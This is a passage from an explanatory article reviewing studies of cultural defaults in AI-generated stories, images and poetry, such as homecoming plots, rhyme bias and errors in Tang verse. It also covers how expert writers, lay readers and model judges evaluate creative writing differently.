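The local details often look like an outsider's idea of the country. Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Norway, point out that heroines in the Norwegian stories are often named Freya, a name that is very rare there today, and that deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords.

They read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled those for many other countries, so their claim about all 236 rests partly on samples. The prompt may also have encouraged the pattern. A request for "a Norwegian story" suggests that the story should be about being Norwegian, which easily leads to heritage and village festivals, and a Norwegian who wanted a thriller set in Oslo would word the request differently.

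### Is it an American plot?

The plot closely resembles those of Hallmark films, a line of American television romances. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, which found that the heroine returns to her small hometown in 40% of them. Self-published romance novels often use the same plot, and GPT-4o mini probably learned from many of those novels.

"Western" is too broad a label for it, though. If the model is imposing a tradition on Norway, that tradition is a recent commercial American one. The best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home to seek his fortune, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

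The generated stories also leave out the romance, which is the main point of a Hallmark film. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that filtering and later training both made the stories blander. Much fiction depends on violence, sex and cruelty, but developers remove violent and sexual text from the training data and then train the model to avoid harmful answers. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites evidence that generated stories are more uniformly cheerful and less exciting than human ones.

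Chinese models also repeat themselves, but with a different plot. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes a test in which popular Chinese models continued the opening of a novel five times each. Their plots were highly similar, and the paper criticises a three-part story common in generated text, in which a hero sets out, conquers an enemy and triumphs. Some of the similarity must come from the shared opening. But this story is very different from one about a woman organising a harvest festival, so models can converge on plots other than those of small-town America.

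Training data and tuning could both be responsible. The homecoming story may have been one of several common plots in the training data, and tuning on raters' slight preference for it could then have made it nearly universal, as with styles A and B in the earlier example.

Researchers could test this by giving the same prompts to an open model before and after post-training. If the homecoming plot were already dominant before, post-training could not be the main cause. Bhatt and colleagues tested only the post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma.

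### Naming a town or an epic

India has more than a billion people and many literary traditions, so a request for an "Indian" story is vague. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked six models for stories about people from particular places in India, on subjects such as weddings and festivals. They recruited 108 people from 71 regions to mark misrepresentations in 540 of these stories. The annotators found at least one in 88% of the stories and marked about five passages per story. In an earlier round, a participant objected to a story in which characters ate khakhra, a ready-to-eat Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast.

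The 88% includes some errors that have little to do with culture, since bad grammar and faulty logic were two of the seven categories. Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into questions, and the models answered 77% of them correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages. So the models often had the right information but didn't use it in their stories. Adding more facts about Gujarat to the training data might therefore help less than expected.

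Models' stories seem to match the requested culture better when the prompt names a tradition rather than a country. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories from the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. On average, both models' stories were closer to translations from the requested tradition than to translations from the other two.

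Rathore also found that stories for different traditions resembled one another, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.66, where 1 means identical, and calls this partial homogenisation. But those figures compare averages of several stories, which tend to look more alike than single stories do. Judging whether the stories were homogenised would also require a matching figure for the original texts.

Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced lower scores than English ones, but the scoring model was built for English and the reference texts were English translations. A faithful reply in Bengali could score badly because of its language, so the lower scores don't establish that Bengali speakers get less authentic Bengali tales. The study covers only 54 outputs.

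### American suggestions in Indian essays

A model's defaults can also affect what people write themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha gave 60 Indians and 58 Americans four short writing tasks in English. Participants described their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

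The suggestions had little clear effect on what people chose to write about. Sushi was named as the favourite food in three Indian essays written with suggestions and in none written without them, but the share of essays about Christmas barely changed.

The suggestions had a clearer effect on style. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the writer's country fell from 90.6% to 83.5%. On the emails alone, which gave writers little reason to mention Indian or American food, festivals or celebrities, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

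Agarwal and colleagues also compared individual essays. One Indian participant, writing about biryani without AI suggestions, described the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with suggestions, praised its "rich flavors and spices". An unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one written with suggestions ended with family gatherings, gifts and warmth. Both aided essays read as though they were introducing India to a foreigner.

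Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions pushed Indians towards American writing. The suggestions made Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations more similar to unaided American ones, and American essays 0.12 more similar to unaided Indian ones. But essays also became more alike within each country, so both groups may have been moving towards GPT-4o's own style, which could be closer to American writing. The Indians also used the suggestions for more of their text (53%, compared with 42% for the Americans), which alone would have moved their essays further. The statistical tests count each essay in many pairs and treat the pairs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

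### What a wedding picture should include

*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pictures contain what local people expect to see, including both explicit expectations, which the prompt mentions, and implicit ones, which it doesn't. For example, a prompt for a couple exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire, but many Indians would expect both.

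The team used a reference work on national customs to write 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, family, religion and important dates in ten countries. Four image models produced 3,637 pictures, and three people from the relevant country rated each one. Imagen 3 refused 290 of the prompts, mainly because of its rules on depicting children, so its results leave out many scenes.

In Nayak and colleagues' study, raters gave less than full marks for matching the prompt 44% of the time. They reported explicit failures in 68% of these imperfect ratings and implicit failures in 49%, with some ratings including both. These are about 30% and 22% of all ratings. GPT-Image matched prompts best, averaging 0.85 out of 1, and Flux did worst, averaging 0.63.

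In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments were about things the prompt had asked for. Raters in Japan and Iran complained more about things the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as missing rituals, clothing or local settings. A Western-centric default would produce this pattern, because the details a model adds by itself would suit Canada better than Iran. Raters in different countries may also differ in which faults they mention.

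Nayak and colleagues then checked whether automatic metrics agreed with the raters. Unlike LAION's predictor, most of these metrics take the prompt into account. The best of them, UnifiedReward, had a correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt, not far below the raters' correlation with one another, which was 0.38. The metrics did worse at giving reasons. VIEScore, a close second, also explains its scores, and a panel of language models rated the overlap between its explanations and the raters' complaints at 2.19 out of 5.

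The raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with how well an image matched its prompt (0.68) than with image quality (0.45). HPSv2's rating guide, by contrast, puts appeal ahead of prompt match. HPSv2 predicted the overall scores relatively poorly, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to the limited range of its raters and prompts.

Developers can reduce implicit failures by having a language model add the missing details to the prompt. When Nayak and colleagues did this for 200 low-scoring prompts, the average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4, though people didn't check the new pictures. The same technique can add clichés, like the sombreros that Urman and colleagues found in rewritten prompts for Mexico.

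Such ratings mostly concern a picture's content rather than its form, and they are an unreliable way to rank countries. In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) had 30 people from ten countries compare generated landmarks, clothes and food with real photographs. Ethiopia was usually near the bottom for clothes and food, as one would expect from a shortage of training images. But China, which has no shortage of photographs, was often near the bottom too. Each country had only three raters, who judged only their own country, so a country could rank lower because its raters were strict.

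### Disagreement within a country

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, originally planned a checklist for scoring how well image models represent a culture. The project involved 59 people from 19 countries, and workshop participants persuaded the team that a universal checklist wouldn't work. Some pictures seemed "kind of off" in ways people couldn't specify. The team instead formed groups of about three people, including one researcher, for each of eight countries. Gemini made 312 pictures, three for each of 13 prompts per country. The group members wrote down what they expected to see, rated the pictures and then discussed them.

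The groups in Kiden and colleagues' study found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures, and considered half of those demeaning. In CulturalFrames, raters flagged stereotypes in only 10% to 16% of each model's pictures. The difference probably comes from the method. Kiden and colleagues used prompts with little more detail than "a birthday party in Ireland", which left more for the model to fill in. Their evaluators also saw three versions, while CulturalFrames raters saw only one picture per model for each prompt. A single thatched hut might be a fair picture of a Ugandan village, but a series of rural scenes, even for the capital, Kampala, is a pattern.

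Some of the stereotypes had recognisable sources. Irish birthday parties resembled Ireland-themed parties, with shamrocks, flags and leprechaun hats. Mexican evaluators blamed the Pixar film *Coco* for bright decorations that belong to the Day of the Dead, not to everyday life. Pictures of Kazakhstan mixed in Uzbek and Russian clothing.

People from the same country often disagreed about what was wrong:

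| Country | What the picture showed | How the evaluators differed |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Bavarian lederhosen on a "Swiss" person | The German speaker gave it 1 out of 5 for coherence; two French speakers gave it 5 and 4 |
| Nigeria | A Nigerian person | A woman living in Nigeria found it demeaning; two men didn't |
| South Korea | A person with double eyelids | The youngest evaluator found it demeaning; two 57-year-olds didn't |
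| Ireland | Repeated pints of Guinness | Irish people living abroad minded more than those at home |

Groups also disagreed about whether stereotypes do harm. The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture but considered none of them demeaning, because Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to tourists. The Ugandans found 60% of theirs demeaning, and one worried that such pictures would keep tourists away. The groups were so small that replacing one member would change the percentages. But a developer who averaged a country's ratings could lose one member's knowledge, because two French speakers would outvote the only person who recognised the lederhosen as Bavarian.

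### The language of the request

A Hindi speaker asking for a picture of a German would probably type the request in Hindi, and the language itself can change the picture. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, asked seven image models for people of 171 cultural identities in 14 languages. For the German requested in Hindi, they calculated:

score = similarity to the average picture of a German − similarity to the average picture from a Hindi prompt

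A negative score means that the language influenced the picture more than the nationality did. In six of the seven models, the language had a much stronger influence than the nationality for at least two of the 14 languages, and these pictures were often stereotyped. Four of the models, including Flux, weren't advertised as multilingual, so newer systems may handle such requests better. Tests that use only English prompts can't detect this problem, and they leave out the many users who name a country in another language.

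## Poems in English and in other traditions

A model's default style is easier to measure in poems than in stories, because a program can count lines and check whether two words rhyme. Researchers can then compare the results with centuries of human verse.

### What a model writes when asked for a poem

*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compares 5,760 English poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with about 3,700 human poems from two American poetry websites. Most of the prompts given to the models named a form, such as a sonnet or free verse, and the rest asked for just "a poem".

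| | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanzas that are quatrains | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29% | 64% | 65% |
| Mainly iambic poems (hand-checked sample) | just under 40% | almost 74% | about 53% |

The human and generated collections contain different mixes of forms, so the gaps are approximate. GPT-4 could follow many forms, and nearly all its sonnets had exactly 14 lines. But it sometimes used its default style instead of the form requested. When Walsh and colleagues asked for a limerick about social commentary, GPT-4 wrote five rhymed quatrains in mostly iambic metre, rather than five lines with a limerick's bouncing rhythm.

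In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) found that nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others rhymed 93% to 99% of the time when the prompt left rhyme open, as in "Write a poem". A few of these prompts asked for four-line stanzas or pairs of lines, which may have suggested a traditional poem. In a large library of published verse, the share of poems that rhymed stayed between 84% and 91% for three centuries, but was only 4% among postwar poets. Even when the prompt ruled out rhyme or asked for an unrhymed style, the models rhymed 53% of the time on average, ranging from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro.

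Heuser also compared a model with and without post-training, a test still missing for the homecoming stories. He gave two versions of Llama 3.1 the first five lines of existing poems to continue. When the poem was by a postwar poet, the version without post-training rhymed about 10% of the time, and the version tuned to follow instructions rhymed about 60% of the time. This suggests that post-training causes much of the rhyming, at least in Llama. The test doesn't show what the untuned version would write without an unrhymed opening to imitate.

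The training data could still contribute to the excess rhyme. Heuser found that poems in the training data rhymed about as often as poems outside it, but he checked only published literary verse. Hymns, greeting cards and song lyrics could also teach a model that poems rhyme. However, Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* that models they trained on English and German quatrains often rhymed too little.

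### Newer models

Newer models still repeat themselves, but it is less clear whether they still prefer rhymed iambic quatrains. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million English poems with 16 open models, most of them from 2025. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

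The models used a wide range of rhymes but relied heavily on a small share of them. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, but each model's most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of its rhymes. In a much smaller set of human poems, the figure was 12%. Matthews and Hamilton didn't measure metre or stanza form, and they left out closed models, so their study doesn't show whether the latest chatbots have the default that Walsh and colleagues described.

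In *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) found a similar tendency in some models when the prompt specified the form. They gave 30 models the form, metre, rhyme scheme and theme of 203 human poems. Some of the weaker models wrote ballads with the common ABAB rhyme scheme when the prompt specified ABCB, in which only the second and fourth lines rhyme.

### Readers who preferred the imitations

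Postwar poets mostly gave up rhyme, but only a small part of the public reads them. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested people who seldom read poetry. The study used five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky (born 1978), and the first five short poems that ChatGPT 3.5 produced in each poet's style.

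In the first experiment, 1,634 Americans each read ten poems, half by one of the poets and half by ChatGPT, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less.

In the second, 696 other people rated ten of the poems, five human and five generated, on 14 qualities. On a seven-point scale, the generated poems averaged 1.05 points higher for overall quality and 1.17 higher for rhythm. Each generated poem scored higher for overall quality than any of the human poems. Originality was the only quality on which the generated poems had no clear lead. Readers rated a poem's quality 0.81 points lower when told it was by AI than when told it was by a person, so the preference wasn't due to enthusiasm for AI.

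Porter and Machery think readers preferred the generated poems partly because they are easier to understand. The imitation of Sylvia Plath is plainly about sadness. T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" mocks the readers of a defunct newspaper and mentions a 17th-century French moralist, so it means little to someone who doesn't know either. When people in the first experiment explained their guesses, they used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about generated ones. A reader who expects to like human poetry more may assume that a human wrote an easy, likeable poem.

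This explanation is plausible, but Porter and Machery didn't vary how difficult the poems were, and readers may simply have enjoyed the generated poems' rhymes. Across the full set of 100 poems, 89% of the generated ones rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones, and the ratings differed most on rhythm. Comparing easy unrhymed poems with difficult rhymed ones would help separate the two explanations. The ratings also covered only five generated and five human poems, and Porter and Machery had excluded each poet's ten most popular works.

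The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed about the poems' merit in a reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Both findings could be right, since many people may enjoy a poem that a critic finds banal.

The preference could also help explain why tuned models rhyme so much. Suppose raters choose a simple rhymed poem over a difficult unrhymed one two times out of three, or odds of 2 to 1. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the original model's odds of writing the rhymed poem rather than the unrhymed one by 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. It isn't known whether the raters behind these models ever compared such poems.

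### The rules of a Tang poem

Poets of China's Tang dynasty (618–907) wrote much of their verse to rules at least as strict as a sonnet's. Five-character regulated verse has eight lines of five one-syllable characters. The even-numbered lines rhyme, usually on a level tone. Syllables fall into two tone classes, level and oblique, and the second and fourth characters of a line must normally belong to opposite classes. The two lines of a couplet must also contrast at those positions.

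The opening of Du Fu's "Spring View" shows the pattern:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line | *guó* (state) | *pò* (broken) | *shān* (mountains) | *hé* (rivers) | *zài* (remain) |
| Tone class | oblique | oblique | level | level | oblique |
| Second line | *chéng* (city) | *chūn* (spring) | *cǎo* (grass) | *mù* (trees) | *shēn* (deep) |
| Tone class | level | level | oblique | oblique | level |

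The lines are also parallel, with "state" matching "city" and "mountains and rivers" matching "grass and trees". The rules require such matching only in the two middle couplets, so Du Fu adds it here by choice. The tone classes follow medieval pronunciation. In modern Mandarin *guó* has a rising tone, which would count as level, so modern pronunciation isn't enough to check a poem.

### Six models judge one another's Tang poems

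Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, had six small open models write about 15,000 poems in Tang styles. Four of the models came from Chinese developers. Each prompt specified a form, a poet to imitate, a theme, an emotion and an image, such as a sad farewell poem with willows in the manner of Du Fu. They evaluated the results in three steps:

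1. A program measured vocabulary, variety and similarity of meaning.
2. Each of the six models scored the poems of all six, including its own, from 1 to 5 on prosody (tone, rhyme and rhythm), theme, emotion, imagery and language.
3. Human experts scored 150 anonymised poems on the same five criteria, 50 from each of the three models that the others had rated highest.

In the first step, the models produced much of the classical vocabulary, including spring breezes and bright moons, but their imitations of different poets were hard to tell apart. The program also searched for traditional links between images and emotions. It found the moon linked to tranquillity and wild geese to sadness, but it did not find willows linked to sadness in any model. Willows suggest parting in Chinese poetry partly because *liǔ* (willow) sounds like *liú* (to stay).

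The measurement may partly explain the missing link between willows and sadness. The similarity model learned mostly from prose, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so it may miss sadness that a skilled poet conveys through a willow without naming the emotion. The prompts also asked for joyful willow poems as often as sad ones. But the same method did detect a link between wild geese and sadness.

The judging models rated Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma about equally, while the experts gave Qwen 4.53, Gemma 3.76 and DeepSeek 3.72. The experts gave Gemma 1.72 for prosody. Gemma often wrote a seven-character quatrain when the prompt asked for eight lines of five characters each. In one poem, the English word "blown" replaced the seventh character, where the line should have rhymed. The judging models largely missed these faults.

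Ma and colleagues call the experts professional scholars of classical Chinese poetry. Their appendix identifies the experts as one of the lead authors and a collaborator, so they weren't independent of the project. Their involvement matters less for Gemma's worst errors, because anyone can count four lines or notice an English word.

Ma and colleagues call the models' agreement an "echo chamber", in which models with similar training approve of one another's mistakes. The prosody scores support this, since the judges agreed more closely on prosody than on any other criterion and still missed Gemma's errors. The study can't show whether the models would score machine-made verse above human verse, because they scored no human poems. Three of the six gave their own poems lower scores than the other models did. All six are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so larger or newer judges may do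 better.

### Arabic, Hebrew and Greek

A classical Arabic poem typically keeps one metre and one rhyme throughout, and each line has two halves. The metres are patterns of short and long syllables. In the metre *mutaqārib*, each half-line repeats short–long–long four times. Ordinary Arabic spelling leaves out short vowels, so a model trained mostly on ordinary text has to infer much of the rhythm.

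*Fann or Flop* (2025) tested whether models could explain Arabic poems, not write them. Most leading models did well with Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official writing, but struggled with classical forms and historical language. A model with that weakness would probably also judge classical poems poorly.

Researchers can avoid relying on such a judge for metre. *Shaer* (2026), which presents an Arabic poetry generator, checks metre with a separate program trained to recognise it. A language model scores qualities such as meaning and fluency, and people also judge the poems without knowing which system wrote each one. The metre program classifies each line and takes a majority vote, so a ten-line poem could pass with four lines in the wrong metre. A second measure, based on the program's confidence in each line, helps to catch this. *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation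 in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026) gives the judging model the metre and rhetorical devices requested in the prompt, and has two annotators with experience of Arabic poetry rate 400 poems.

*Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes how researchers spent seven months coaching a language model through prompts, as in a poetry workshop. The model learned to write coherent free verse in the style of contemporary Hebrew poets, but the researchers couldn't teach it the consistent rhyme and metre of classical Hebrew poetry. They suggest that a system that predicts one word at a time can't plan ahead for a rhyme. That can't be the whole explanation, since models that work the same way rhyme in English even when told not to. The cause seems more likely to be a shortage of rhymed Hebrew in the training data, or Hebrew spelling, which omits most vowels.

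Models also have trouble recognising rhyme in Modern Greek, so they can't reliably check their own drafts for it, even though Greek spelling shows both the vowels and the stressed syllable. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) tested whether models could identify the rhymes in 40 poems. Rhyming Greek words normally have to match from the stressed vowel to the end, and the stress can fall on any of the last three syllables. The best result was 53.8%, from Claude 4.5 when it reasoned step by step and could consult reference material. Without step-by-step reasoning, its score fell as low as 26.9%. When the stress was on the third syllable from the end, it identified only 21.9% of the rhymes, compared with 65.6% and 47.5% for the other two positions. GPT-4o and Mistral Large also did worst on that type.

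This failure may come from a shortage of Greek text. A preference for Western traditions can't explain it, because Greek poetry is among the oldest parts of the Western canon. Habits learned from English may also contribute, since long rhymes of this kind are uncommon in serious English verse, but the test can't separate the two causes.

### Which of these failures are Western?

The clearest English influence is Gemma's tendency to put English words into Chinese lines. There is much less evidence that models impose English forms on other traditions. When Gemma didn't follow the requested form, it usually wrote a seven-character quatrain, a Tang form. The Hebrew model had trouble rhyming at all, which would be unexpected if it were applying English conventions.

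The rhymed iambic quatrain is an old-fashioned English norm. Walsh and colleagues, like Heuser, asked for poems in English, so they found a narrow default within English poetry. A contemporary American poet who writes free verse has as much reason to object to that default as a reader of Urdu does.

A model can also follow a form's countable rules but miss what readers of that form expect. A traditional Japanese haiku has a word that indicates the season and a break between two images, but many English speakers know only the pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. In an example from Matthews and Hamilton, one model wrote a prompt that specified only a haiku's syllable pattern and its theme, prison. Two other models opened their haiku with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine", and ended with hope and freedom. Reducing haiku to a syllable count is a habit of English-language teaching,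 so this example has a Western source, but it is only one prompt.

By contrast, all six models, including the four from China, missed the sadness that Chinese poetry associates with willows. English poetry also associates willows with grief, as in Desdemona's song in *Othello*, so a model that had imported English symbolism should have made its willows sad. If the measurement is right, the models failed to learn the Chinese association and didn't replace it with a Western one.

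The judges' failure to notice prosody doesn't seem to reflect a Western bias either, because the Chinese models shared it. Model judges don't always favour generated poems. In Li and colleagues' study of English verse, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the human poems 4.22 out of 5 for overall quality and the best model's poems 3.20, though it recognised some of the human poems, which may have raised their scores. The researchers chose Gemini because it agreed with human experts more often than two other models did in a pilot, and seven experts then checked a sample of its scores. For Tang verse, a program could also catch many of Gemma's errors by counting the characters and looking up their medieval tones, which would leave the experts more time to judge imagery such as the willows.

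## Fiction judged by trained writers, lay readers and models

People who seldom read poetry preferred ChatGPT's imitations of famous poets to the poets' own work, while one critic called ChatGPT's poetry banal. These opinions came from separate exercises, so they don't show how much training changes a reader's judgement. For fiction, trained writers and ordinary readers have judged the same passages of English prose, which allows a closer comparison.

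### Imitating fifty authors

For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, 27 of whom had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree for creative writers. The writers chose authors to imitate from a list of 50, including Alice Munro, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage. They then wrote a passage of at most 450 words based on the summary. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions.

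In a second condition, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had a model summarise each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the passage that the writers were imitating out of the training data.

Judges then compared a human passage with an AI passage on the same subject, without knowing which was which. The expert judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people born in the United States or the United Kingdom. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair. The table gives the share of pairs in which the majority chose the AI passage.

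| Question | Judges | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Experts | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Which is better written? | Lay readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Experts | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Lay readers | 47.3% | 80.0% |

Experts chose the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and preferred the AI passage after fine-tuning. Lay readers leaned towards AI on quality both times, but with only 150 pairs, a 56% preference could be chance. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) settles this with a larger sample of 516 general readers. Its results imply that these readers chose the prompted AI passage as better written in about 57% of some 2,850 judgements. This is a small but clear preference on quality, and the readers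 had no preference on style.

The experts agreed less than the majority votes suggest. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe six- to eightfold preferences for the human passages, but these ratios are the square of the ordinary odds. When judging quality, an individual expert chose the human passage about 73% of the time, or a little under 3 to 1.

Even so, the two groups' choices would train very different generators. If a model were equally likely to write like the human writers or like the prompted models, and a developer tuned it with β = 0.1 on the lay readers' choices, it would write like the prompted models about 95% of the time. Tuned on the experts' choices instead, it would write like the human writers practically all the time.

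The fine-tuned model beat trained writers, but the task was imitation, which isn't their usual work. No judge compared its passages with the real authors' own, which people might have recognised or found online. The 90 pairs used to test it also included only 30 AI passages, each matched with three human ones. Still, the change is too large to dismiss, since experts had chosen GPT-4o's passages only 12% of the time when it worked from a prompt. Of the three prompted models, lay readers liked GPT-4o best and experts liked Claude best, so the ranking also depended on who was judging.

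Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning removed habits that experts dislike. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to reject the prompted passages that the detector scored as most likely to be AI-written, but lay readers didn't. Cliché density accounted for only about 16% of that link.

The result also fits Krea's argument that a model should follow one definite taste instead of an average. But the fine-tuned models differed from the prompted ones both in training on good books and in training on a single author. Fine-tuning one model on all 30 authors would help to show which difference mattered.

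### "Unbearably long" sentences

When the judges explained their choices, lay readers often said the passage they preferred flowed well or was easier to follow, and they described its emotional effect in general terms, such as "moving". One, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so this reader was partly objecting to something the imitation got right.

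Experts wrote longer explanations than lay readers, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the imagery. In one pair of passages, an expert praised the first for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, saying they made the main character believable. A lay reader had to reread that passage and preferred the other for its simple language.

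Experts particularly disliked explanation. Two of them criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for spelling out the narrator's discomfort among rich people. They preferred the version in which she watches a confident girl eat yogurt and remarks that she didn't know what yogurt was at the time.

These differences weren't absolute. In interviews after the experiment, when the writers learned which passages were by AI, one admitted they had been "looking primarily for just readability".

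The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, experts' agreement on writing quality ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, and lay readers' from 0.07 to 0.22. Chakrabarty and Dhillon take this as a reason to use experts for such tasks. But the experts' agreement may come partly from shared training, and the lay readers' disagreement may reflect varied tastes. Asking lay readers to judge the same pair twice would help to show whether it does.

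### Experts from American writing programmes

All 28 experts lived in the United States, a restriction Chakrabarty and Dhillon attribute to tax and payment rules. They were racially diverse, but all were between 25 and 35, and most came from a few leading programmes, such as those at Iowa, Michigan and New York University. One expert said that many students arrive at these programmes with "the same canon". Another compared the sameness of AI prose to "the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs".

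Their dislike of explanation also has a local history. "Show, don't tell" was a slogan of American writing programmes in the 1940s and 1950s, according to the literary critic Mark McGurl, whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite. The experts applied that rule when they objected to the Ernaux imitation. Many Victorian novelists broke it freely by having the narrator comment on the characters, and folk tales that end with a moral break it too. Readers trained in other traditions might have excused the explanation or even wanted it.

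The human passages came from the same group as the experts, who may also have recognised and rewarded habits they shared. Although the list of authors was international, everyone read Han Kang, Ernaux and Haruki Murakami in English, so their judgments of style partly reflected the translators' work. Anyone who shares the philosopher David Hume's hope that qualified critics can settle questions of taste would need to consult critics trained elsewhere as well.

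### Are there two kinds of reader?

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for types of reader without first sorting people into experts and others. They combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. They started from the idea that each reader gives each feature a personal weight:

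U_j(x) = w_j1 x_1 + w_j2 x_2 + … + w_j17 x_17

Here x_1 to x_17 are the story's features, and w_j1 to w_j17 are the weights for reader j. In practice, Marco and colleagues trained a more flexible model on each reader's choices, recorded how much it relied on each feature, and grouped readers with similar patterns.

The readers fell into two groups. One was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended more on vocabulary, sentence structure and ease of reading. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. Literature students were in both groups.

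The groups also differed in how often they preferred AI, but they had read different stories. The table covers four of the five datasets.

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
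| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The more expert readers also judged the work of more accomplished human writers, and either difference could lower the preference for AI. The choice of stories could also distort the grouping. If the stories in one dataset differ mainly in sentence length, sentence length will seem to matter most to everyone who read them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's comparison is stronger evidence of a difference between readers because both groups judged the same pairs.

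Lay taste also varied with the material. In contrast to the complaint about Wallace, the business students often preferred film synopses with longer, more complex sentences, provided the text scored as easy to read on other measures.

### Rare phrases and good phrases

A developer who wants to avoid choosing between readers might measure originality by checking how rare a text's phrases are in a huge collection of writing. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared this measure with the judgement of 26 professional writers. The writers marked phrases in passages from *The New Yorker* and in AI versions of those passages. To count as creative, a phrase had to make sense, fit its context and seem original.

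The writers were more likely to judge rarer phrases creative, but about 91% of their verdicts on the rarest quarter were still negative. A GPT-5 phrase about "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was rare but didn't work in context. "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story, used a common word pattern but counted as creative because it expressed the distance between two partners. The writers came from American MFA mailing lists and a freelancing website, so their idea of what works is probably close to that of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts.

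Saakyan and colleagues then had GPT-5 count original phrases and awkward phrases in other passages, and checked which count predicted people's choices. Three expert writers tended to choose the passage with more original phrases, and the number of awkward ones made no clear difference. Visitors to Arena, the public voting website, tended to reject the passage with more awkward phrases, and having more original ones helped a passage only slightly.

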